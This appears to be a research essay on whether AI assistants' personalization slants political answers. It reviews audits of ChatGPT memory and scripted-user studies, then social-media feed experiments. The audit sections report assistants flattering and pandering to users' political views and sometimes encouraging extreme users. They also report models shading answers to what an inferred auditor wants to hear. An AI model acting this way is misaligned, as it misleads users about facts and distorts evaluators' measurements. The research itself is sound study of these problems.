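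A company can therefore affect both t and d without changing its assistant's capabilities. If a sign-up screen asks new users whether they want a progressive or a conservative assistant, many more will probably end up with a partisan one than if the same options are three menus deep. If the screen also offers "show me the main views on each side", some of those users will probably choose that instead. X lets users turn off algorithmic ranking, and Bluesky lets them subscribe to ranking systems built by third parties, but Capozza and colleagues report that few people on social media switch feeds without a prompt.

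### What people who customize assistants ask for

*I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) asked 169 people in the United States and Britain why they had customized an AI and how they had done it. They answered open questions in writing, and most had customized ChatGPT or another OpenAI product. The researchers sorted their motives into seven overlapping themes:

| Motive | Share of participants |
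|---|---|
| More useful practical help | 83% |
| Emotional support or company | 40% |
| Trust and reliability | 24% |
| More pushback | 19% |
| A more human or more tool-like manner | 14% |
| Creativity or play | 14% |
| An extension of oneself | 10% |

None of the themes is political. The last comes closest, since it includes people who wanted an AI to share their values and priorities as well as their writing style. Nearly twice as many wanted an assistant that would disagree with them. One participant asked for an AI that would be "harsh on me when I wasn't getting all my tasks done". Another had told a model to stop agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". So some customization is intended to reduce sycophancy. But the questionnaire did not ask about politics, so people who had given their assistant a partisan outlook may not have thought to mention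 it.

About 70 percent had revised their settings after first finishing them. They put more thought into their choices than a single click requires, but they were mostly thinking about how to get better help.

### Published figures on take-up

A search found no published figure for the share of users who write custom instructions, pick a persona or change their memory controls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says that the feature is available on every plan, but availability doesn't show how many people use it. The company clearly has the means to count these users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents a study of consumer use from when the product had 700 million weekly users, and OpenAI has since published breakdowns of messages by topic and by users' self-reported age for September 2026.

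Skjuve and colleagues screened 1,071 people who had reported experience with social AI for a questionnaire, and turned away 858 who did not clearly answer yes when asked if they had personalized an "AI companion" in a lasting way. That leaves 20 percent, or 18 percent without the 16 people who had misunderstood the question. This figure may be too high for users in general, because paid survey-takers may be keener on new technology. It may also be too low, because the word "companion" may have led people who had only given ChatGPT some work instructions to answer no.

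For lack of a better estimate, I assume t is 20 percent. If d is 10 percent, the share who wanted an extension of themselves, then p is 2 percent. If d is 24 percent, the Democrats' share of time in the liberal version of the news app, then p is about 5 percent. Nobody has measured d, and both of these substitutes may be too high. The first includes people who only wanted an assistant to write like them, and the second comes from an app that showed every user the political choice. But d could also be higher than these reasons suggest, because strong partisans may be more likely than other people to customize an assistant.

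### From a news app to an assistant

TailorMadeTimes was tested on volunteers, and about a fifth of the 17,854 people who completed the recruitment survey installed the app. Those who installed it followed the news more and trusted AI more than those who did not. About 88 percent had at least some college education, compared with 63 percent of Americans, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 43 to 24 percent. Trust in AI made no systematic difference to which versions people read, so the volunteers' greater trust probably did not skew those choices. But many people open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet or write a letter, and may never think of it as having a political setting.

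People may also change their AI's politics by accident. Someone who tells an assistant to "be direct and skip the caveats" probably wants shorter answers, but on a disputed question the caveats may contain the other side's evidence. Researchers who count only openly political choices, such as selecting "Liberal", would miss this user.

The biggest difference between the news app and AI assistants is that the app never guessed anyone's politics. People have to change explicit settings themselves, but most assistants come with memory switched on and can infer users' preferences unless they turn it off. Suppose that 90 percent of users leave memory on and that the assistant has correctly inferred the politics of a third of them. With these invented numbers, assistants could slant their answers toward the politics of 30 percent of users, at least six times the estimate for settings that people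 choose themselves.

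## Testing whether settings change what an assistant says

An assistant that has guessed a user's politics may still give that user the same answers it gives everyone else. Companies train assistants to avoid taking sides on some subjects, and a note about a user's diesel vans is irrelevant to most questions. Researchers can only find out whether the answers differ by auditing the assistant.

Published audits have produced results that seem to disagree but can both be right, because the researchers tested different kinds of users and measured different things. In one audit, ChatGPT's memory moved answers toward the user's party by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. In another, assistants moved toward the user's view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

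### How to design an audit

The basic method comes from research on discrimination, in which researchers send employers job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. If employers call back fewer applicants with names that suggest they are Black, the name must be the reason. Researchers auditing an assistant vary the user's politics instead, and must keep everything else the same, including the wording of the question, the date and the version of the assistant. If one test user asks about "gun rights" and another about "gun violence", the answers they get may differ because of the wording alone.

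An assistant's answers also vary by chance, so a setting has an effect only if answers to different users differ more than repeated answers to the same user do.

Testers need to count refusals separately from scored answers. Suppose a tester scores answers about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). One assistant gives liberals answers that score 9 and conservatives answers that score 1, a second gives everyone a balanced answer that scores 5, and a third refuses to answer, which the tester records as a 5. All three average 5 across the two groups, but only the first adapts to its users. The average also wouldn't show whether an assistant answers conservatives but refuses liberals.

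Another language model usually then scores the thousands of answers. Testers should compare its scores with people's, although people are not a perfect standard either. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants graded the same conversations for behaviors such as flattery and pushback. Their grades had a correlation of only 0.41, and each of them agreed more closely with an AI judge than with the other person. Using two AI judges from different companies helps, but if they share a bias, comparing their scores would not expose it.

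The last requirement is to test the product people use. Most audits go through the API, a programming interface that lets software send questions directly to a model. This is cheap and fast, but it leaves out the hidden instructions, memory and other layers that a company adds in its app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems through the API and the chatbot interface, with memory switched off. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

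The gap between the app and the API was much larger on one test of sycophancy. The test describes a personal dispute twice, with right and wrong reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the user both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API questions barely reduced the overall gap in scores.

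An audit describes one product at one time, and a tester can't simply add a correction to API results to find out how ChatGPT behaves. Kirgis and colleagues held 20-message conversations in which an AI played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, whereas GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT. When they tested one API model again two months later, its behavior had completely reversed. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, also found that some differences between the API and ChatGPT changed direction from one model version to the next.

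### The Princeton midterm audit

The Princeton researchers met most of these requirements by testing people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, they recruited 160 people in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They surveyed participants about their politics without sharing the survey with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions to ChatGPT through their accounts and recorded the replies. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if you care most about the cost of living.

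The extension submitted each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to the Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to the Republicans). The judges weren't told whether memory had been on.

Four answers are better than two because they help researchers separate the effect of memory from the variation between answers given under the same setting. Suppose a Republican's memory-off answers score 0 and +1, and both memory-on answers score +2. The memory-on answers differ from the memory-off answers by 2, 1, 2 and 1, or 1.5 on average. But the two memory-off answers already differ from each other by 1, so memory accounts for only the remaining 0.5. With one answer per setting, a researcher might have seen a difference of 2 and attributed all of it to memory.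 With a second memory-on answer, researchers can also check whether memory makes ChatGPT's replies more or less consistent.

In the actual audit, the extra difference was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This is how far memory moved the slant of the answers in either direction. Movement toward the user's own party, measured separately, was 0.10 SD, or about 0.08 points. If the shift is the same size for both parties, memory creates a gap of roughly 0.17 points between the answers given to a typical Democrat and a typical Republican.

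Few readers would notice a difference that small in a single answer. But memory could produce the same average by shifting every answer slightly or by shifting only one answer in twelve by a whole point. The second pattern would matter more to the people who received the shifted answers.

The slant was also hard to see because it came mostly from what the answers emphasized. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to the voting-advice questions, and the tone barely changed. The Center for Information Technology Policy reported in a version published nine days earlier that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

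A very different election test shows how much results depend on the question and on how the model is accessed. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report on a study that used the API and ordered the models to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent. These forced choices show a strong lean in each model, but OpenAI replied that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton result supports that reply, since ChatGPT very rarely recommended a candidate to users who asked in an ordinary way.

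Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy calls its estimate preliminary, and the evidence that memory shifts answers toward the user's party is weaker than the evidence that it changes their slant at all. ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so the audit measures what memory adds, not the whole effect of personalization. It also covers only one product over four days, in accounts whose owners were willing to install the extension.

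### Six models and five topics

Researchers cannot tell from real accounts why an answer changed, because the accounts' owners differ in age, job and much else besides politics. Scripted users, which avoid that problem, were the basis of *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, for which the political scientist Joan Timoneda held 7,500 conversations with models from six companies. Each scripted user revealed a view on one topic while chatting for seven messages, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of model, topic and type of user.

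Two AI judges classified each reply as either a refusal or an answer that took a position. A reply that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. The judges agreed on 93.9 percent of replies. Their scores for the answers correlated at 0.92 with each other, but at only 0.74 with a human coder's scores on a sample of 700.

The topics ranged from trivial to morally settled. All six models shifted toward the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which shows that they can adapt. Every model condemned Nazism to every user, including one who sympathized with the Nazi period. Abortion and climate change, which lie between these extremes, produced very different results. The stance scores below run from 0 to 10, where 10 means legal in all cases for abortion and full agreement with the scientific consensus for climate change.

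| Model | Abortion: share refused | Abortion: lowest and highest average stance for any type of user | Climate: average for strong skeptics | Climate: average for users who strongly accept the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate in the few answers it gave | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
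| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | No answers | 9.47 | 10.00 |

Timoneda calls each pattern a speech regime, meaning a policy on whom to answer and what to tell them. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and adjusted its position to the user. Its answers to strong liberals supported legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives averaged near the middle. Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude answered strong conservatives 35 percent of the time and other users 3 percent, but its answers to conservatives did not reliably agree with them. DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral usually refused, but their rare answers moved toward the user's views. The sizes of these shifts are less certain than GPT-5.5's because they rest on fewer than 200 answers per model.

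A model can also take sides before anyone asks it a direct question. DeepSeek's replies to the user's last statement about abortion averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. When the user then asked the question directly, the model usually declined to take a position. A test that used only the direct question would have missed most of this difference.

An assistant's behavior on one contested issue doesn't predict its behavior on another. When the topic was Catalan independence, DeepSeek answered most users and adapted its answers to them, while Claude refused almost everyone regardless of their views. Timoneda also tested the assistants on gun control with the users from the abortion test, who had not mentioned guns before. Only Grok's answers on guns followed the users' views on abortion.

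The climate results bear most directly on whether people share the same understanding of the facts. Four models gave skeptics and believers nearly the same account of the science. Grok's average was 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing, but fell to 6.78 for strong skeptics. Between 22 and 31 percent of its answers to skeptics took their side, treating warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Gemma took a position in only about half of its replies to skeptics. When it did, it stayed close to the consensus, but many skeptics, the people who most needed to hear the evidence, did not get a clear statement of it.

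These findings show that a company can let an assistant adapt its answers about pizza while keeping its answers about climate science consistent. They don't show exactly what happens in the companies' apps, because Timoneda tested the GPT, Claude and Grok models through their APIs and ran the three open models locally. Both methods leave out the layers that Wang and colleagues found to matter.

Results also go out of date. Timoneda had run the same abortion script on an older model, Grok 3, in February 2026. When Grok 3 answered, it agreed with users on both sides, but by July Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. The change looks small if refusals count as 5, because the average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72.

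### Why some audits find much larger effects

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), political scientists at Vanderbilt University, had language models play people with various political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology. They found that the assistants moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The assistants also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views, whom the assistants sometimes encouraged to act on those views.

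Different confidence in the same fact is closer to fragmentation than anything in the Princeton results. But the 60 to 90 percent figure is the share of conversations in which the assistant moved toward the user, not how far it moved. If answers drifted at random, they would move toward the user about half the time, so 60 percent may be only a little above chance, while 90 percent is far above it.

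A rough conversion puts the two audits on one scale. If scores vary in a bell curve, the Princeton shift of 0.10 SD means that an answer with memory on would be closer to the user's side than an answer with memory off about 53 percent of the time. Reaching 60 to 90 percent would require a shift of about 0.4 to 1.8 SD. *AI Pandering* did not define convergence this way, so these figures are not estimates of its effect, but they suggest that the two audits differ in more than their units.

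Part of the reason is the information the assistant has about the user. The Princeton participants' memories held whatever had come up in everyday use, and many may have held nothing political, whereas scripted users talk about little besides politics. It can also take many messages to get ChatGPT to remember a political opinion. While preparing *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated a set of opinions up to ten times in new accounts, and ChatGPT saved none of them. It stored a view on abortion only after eight messages, and it stored nothing about gun rights after eleven. Those tests used GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's newer memory draws on past chats more broadly, so it may pick up politics more easily.

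Their study is also a rare comparison of explicit configuration, through custom instructions, and inferred configuration, through memory. Once the assistant had a persona's opinions, both changed its answers in similar ways. The conservative persona's answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and the liberal persona's mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. With only eight questions per persona, the study can't show which has the stronger effect, but it gives no reason to assume that a setting the user never chose has less influence.

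Longer conversations also give an assistant more chances to adapt. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, each user made four statements, and the judges scored DeepSeek's reply to each one. There were five types of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each step along that range moved the reply toward the user by 0.35 points after the first statement and 1.08 points after the fourth. Most of the Princeton questions, by contrast, were requests for information, with nothing to argue about.

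For typical users of ChatGPT in late 2026, the Princeton figure is the better estimate. The scripted audits apply to people who argue politics with an assistant at length. These people are probably a minority, but their views may matter most for polarization. How much either kind of answer changes beliefs is a separate question.

### Advisers and debating partners

Knowing more about a user doesn't always make an assistant more agreeable. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a short profile of an invented user, with traits such as age, education and personality, but didn't tell them how to use it. An AI judge then compared each personalized answer with a generic one. If the profile made no difference, the personalized answers would win half the comparisons on each quality.

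When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answer was more comforting in 65.8 percent of comparisons, but it more readily accepted the user's description of the problem in only 26.8 percent. With a profile, the models more often challenged how the user saw the situation. For example, if someone asks how to make a colleague reply to emails faster, a model whose profile of the user mentions anxiety might suggest working on the worry instead.

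In debates, where the model had taken a position and the user simply agreed or disagreed with it, the profile had the opposite effect. The personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4 percent of comparisons. In a test on one model, adding a neutral passage had no effect, which showed that the extra text was not the cause. Demographic details alone made the model more open.

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of a model, with one repeatedly challenging the other. Giving the defending model the challenger's profile did not by itself make it change its position significantly more often, but it did change significantly more often when the challenger also built its arguments around personal experience. That may be sycophancy, but a concrete example can also make an argument better, and the test can't separate these explanations. All the users were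 simulated, and none of the profiles mentioned politics.

The same person can use an assistant as an adviser and as a debate partner within a few minutes. "Which candidate's tax plan would help my business?" is a request for advice, while "I think you're wrong about taxes" starts a debate. Kelley and Riedl recommend judging an assistant differently in each role. An audit that includes only requests for advice could make personalization look safer than it is.

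### What the assistant assumes about the person testing it

Audits usually need a baseline, such as the answers the assistant gives to someone who has revealed nothing about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that this baseline is not neutral, because a model may treat a standard political questionnaire as a sign that a researcher is asking and adapt its answers to what a researcher is likely to want to hear.

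Researchers gave six models three common political tests and collected 30,990 responses. On 500 questions that divide the American parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the same questions began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. A single sentence was enough to produce a large shift, so the length of a conversation can't be the only factor. But an open statement of party is a much stronger cue than most of what an assistant stores in memory.

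Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised the share only to between 85 and 93 percent. A finer measure of how closely the models' answers matched each party's showed a rightward shift eight times as large as the leftward one. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were already answering as if to a progressive. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time for a user who had given no identity, 87 percent for a stated progressive and 19 percent for a stated conservative. When asked to guess who the user was, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic.

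A simpler explanation for at least part of the imbalance is that a model that starts near the left end of the scale has much more room to move right than left. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's description of the asker's wishes may have little to do with how it produces its answers. Their evidence supports the conclusion that a questionnaire score depends partly on who the model infers is asking, but they don't dismiss the leftward lean as an illusion.

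This makes it harder to measure how far a setting moves an assistant from its default. If the answers a conservative gets differ from the default answers more than those a liberal gets, the conservative's setting may be stronger, or the default may already suit the liberal. Comparing the two sets of answers directly avoids that problem.

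## Learning from experiments on social media feeds

Audits measure how much an assistant's answers change, but readers may disbelieve a slanted answer or soon forget it. For about two decades, researchers have studied a similar problem in recommender systems, the software that picks films, videos, news and social media posts for each user. Some of their experiments followed thousands of people for months, so they offer a first estimate of how personalization affects beliefs.

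The filter bubble prediction combines three claims: feeds narrow what people see, algorithms rather than users cause the narrowing, and the narrowing changes people's attitudes. Any one of these can be true without the others. A conservative may see mostly conservative posts because she follows her conservative friends, and she may have held the same opinions before she opened an account.

### How narrow feeds are

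Early studies found little narrowing of what users saw. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) reviews two of them. One found that a film recommender exposed users to slightly narrower content over time, and the other found no strong evidence of a filter bubble on Google News. Findings on YouTube are mixed. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), one study found a filter bubble that was most pronounced for right-leaning users, while another, of 800 political channels, found that recommendations favored mainstream and politically neutral videos.

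The best data come from Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used the company's own records to measure what American adults saw there in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 percent of posts from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning as the user, and 14.7 percent from sources with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

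Very little of this content was political. Politics made up 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7 percent. Holiday photos posted by a liberal user's liberal aunt, for example, count as content from a like-minded source.

### Whether users or algorithms do the narrowing

In early 2018, the economist Ro'ee Levy recruited 37,494 Facebook users and randomly offered some of them subscriptions to four liberal news outlets and others subscriptions to four conservative ones. The offers made subscribing easy, and a control group got none. Levy (2024) reports in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* that 59 percent of people offered outlets that matched their politics subscribed to at least one, compared with 48 percent of people offered outlets from the other side.

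They then saw fewer posts from the opposing outlets than the other group saw from the matching ones. To find out why, Levy wrote the number of posts a person sees from an outlet as

E = S × P × U,

where S is 1 if the person subscribes to the outlet and 0 if not, P is the share of the feed that the platform gives to an outlet the person subscribes to, and U is the total number of posts the person looks at. The user decides S and U, and the algorithm largely decides P. Suppose a liberal subscribes to both HuffPost and Fox News, which post equally often, and looks at 1,000 posts. If the platform gives HuffPost 2 percent of the feed and Fox 1 percent, she sees 20 posts from one and 10 from the other, although she chose both.

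Levy found that all three factors contributed to the gap, and that none explained more than about 40 percent of it. Facebook's algorithm did show people fewer posts from opposing outlets, even after they had subscribed to them, but this accounted for only part of the gap.

YouTube's recommendations seem to affect what people watch more than their own preferences do, at least within one sitting. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the site on which people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, viewers chose the next one from four real YouTube recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and in the balanced version two did.

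Conservatives with the slanted menu chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than those with the balanced menu, about the difference random clicking would produce. Liberals with the slanted menu chose liberal videos 6 points more often than those with the balanced menu. With either menu, people picked their own side's videos only 4 to 5 points more often than chance. Their preferences may have been stronger than this suggests, because viewers often found it hard to tell a video's politics from its thumbnail.

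An algorithm can also change what users later choose for themselves. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that moved some users of X, formerly Twitter, from a feed that showed the newest posts first to the one ranked by X's algorithm. Those users became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their decisions to follow these accounts looked like free choices, although many of the users would not have made them without the algorithm. Someone who writes a political instruction for an assistant may likewise be acting on an opinion that the assistant's earlier answers encouraged.

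### Experiments that changed which side people saw

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several experiments with consenting users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced participants' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months. Participants spent much less time on the platforms. According to a summary by IDDP (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers still detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

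Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble idea more directly. For three months they pushed down posts from like-minded sources in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 Facebook users. Like-minded content fell to 36.2 percent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. Opposing content rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, because much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning. The intervention had no detectable effect on any of the eight main measures, which included dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The study could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and it found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups.

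These are strong results about a modest change to established users' feeds. Nyhan and colleagues point out that Facebook is a small part of most people's information, that opinions are hard to move during a heated election, and that they could not measure the effects of years of earlier use. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and an increase might have a larger effect.

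Bagchi and colleagues questioned whether the comparison was fair in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), objecting that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to suppress misinformation. If so, the control group's feed contained less misinformation than usual, and the study by Guess and colleagues may have understated the harm that Facebook's ordinary algorithm does. The academics could test only changes that Meta had approved, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

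Levy's experiment, which did not need Meta's cooperation, found that reading the other side's news made people dislike that side slightly less but did not change their political opinions. About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. Levy subtracted each person's thermometer rating of the other party from their rating of their own. This gap was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered matching ones. Levy estimates a difference of 0.96 degrees for those who subscribed. The offer had no effect on an index of 20 questions about current political issues.

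Levy also estimates that a feed with equal shares of matching and opposing news would shrink the gap by 3.94 degrees. This estimate extrapolates from a small measured effect to a much larger change in the feed, since only 17 percent of the relevant posts in the control group came from opposing outlets. The result from Nyhan and colleagues is a reason to doubt that the effect would grow in proportion to that change.

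The YouTube experiments, which involved 8,883 people in total, tested increases in one-sided content during viewing sessions that averaged 23 minutes. In most comparisons, offering more one-sided videos had no detectable effect on opinions, trust in the media or dislike of the other party. The exceptions were shifts in policy opinions of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in one of the minimum wage studies. A fourth experiment removed the choice of videos and showed some people increasingly extreme ones, but the rising extremity had no detectable effect either. Liu and colleagues could not rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group.

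### Turning X's algorithm on

If a feed has already changed a user's opinions, removing it may not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues could test this in summer 2023 because X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

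Switching the algorithmic feed on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable on every ground the survey listed, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithmic feed off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither change affected dislike of the other party or which party people identified with.

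The ranked feed showed posts from news organizations 58 percent less often than the chronological feed and posts from political activists 27 percent more often. Conservative posts were 20 percent more likely to appear and liberal posts 3 percent more likely. People who had switched to the ranked feed also followed more conservative activists and would keep seeing their posts after switching back. This could explain why turning an algorithm off has so little effect, and it makes the Meta experiments less reassuring than they seemed.

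Only about 1,200 participants had used the chronological feed before the study, and they had deliberately left X's default. Another possible explanation is that they react to political posts differently from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

X's algorithm also raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, rather than building a separate bubble for each side. But the change in opinions seemed to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, so pushing everyone in the same direction could still widen the gap between the parties. A company that slanted an assistant's default could have the same effect, even if users configured nothing.

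### Moving hostile posts up and down

The experiments above changed whose posts people saw or how the platform ordered them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead selected posts by what the posts expressed. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

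In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, the researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political posts. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and a biased reading of political facts. The researchers classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up 10.6 percent of what participants normally saw.

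For the first three days the extension changed nothing, so that the researchers could record each person's starting point. For the next seven days it ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group:

- In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. The treated group saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group. Nothing disappeared, because the team worried about censorship, as co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News, and anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the posts.
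- In the second, with 529 people, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds. These posts took the reader's own political side. The treated group saw 23 percent more hostile content than the control group.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the other party on the feeling thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who had seen more hostile posts were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. If someone would otherwise have rated the other party at 30, a week of the calmer feed would raise that to about 32. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the American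 parties. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

Short surveys inside the feed showed effects of about the same size or a little larger. People with fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by about 5 points on a 100-point scale) and less sadness (by about 4 points) while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

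Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than two degrees. Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts had about the same effect as adding a few. The added posts may have been unusually effective because they matched the reader's politics, or the estimates may be too uncertain to compare. The study took place during a heated campaign and did not test whether the effect lasted. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn, in a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, that what was true of Twitter four years ago might not apply to X today.

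In a longer study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found an effect in the same direction. They changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. They tested five ways of ranking or adding posts, such as promoting compassionate posts, demoting insults, or adding news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the changes reduced an index of dislike between the parties by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people became cooler toward their own side. This figure is not quite comparable to the two degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' study, which measured only warmth toward the other party.

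Despite the improvement, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a system, because their extension could not change feeds on phones and people writing posts had no reason to adapt to it.

### Whether hostility matters more than agreement

| Experiment | People and duration | What changed | Feelings about the parties | Political opinions |
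|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months | Newest posts first | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377, 3 months | A third less like-minded content | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Levy | 17,635, about 2 months | Offers of opposing or matching news | Gap 0.58 degrees smaller with opposing news | No detectable effect |
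| Liu and colleagues | 8,883, about 23 minutes | One-sided video menus or sequences | No detectable effect of slanted menus | Mostly none, a few small shifts |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965, 7 weeks | X's algorithm on or off | No detectable effect | 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256, 10 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 colder toward the other party | Not a main outcome |
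| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, 6 months | Calmer posts, less hostility or more news | Gap about 1.5 degrees smaller | Not a main outcome |

What a post expresses may matter more than whether it agrees with the reader, according to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain. Two of the experiments fit this idea well. Nyhan and colleagues removed about a third of like-minded content, but uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw, and their feelings did not change. Piccardi and colleagues removed most of the hostile posts, which were a much smaller part of the feed, and people's feelings did change.

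But these studies used different platforms in different elections, and none of them varied hostility and agreement separately. That would take four groups of readers, each seeing either hostile or civil posts from either their own side or the other. The other studies also complicate the pattern. Levy changed only the political side of the news, and readers' feelings changed slightly. In the study by Stray and colleagues, adding news reduced dislike by 0.044 SD, about as much as promoting compassionate posts while demoting hostile ones (0.042 SD).

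The experiments provide less evidence about shared facts. Nyhan and colleagues found no change in belief in false claims, and Stray and colleagues found no change in knowledge of the news, even among people who received more of it. This is mild evidence against fragmentation, but people can pass a news quiz and still disagree about which newspapers or statistics to trust.

### From feeds to assistants

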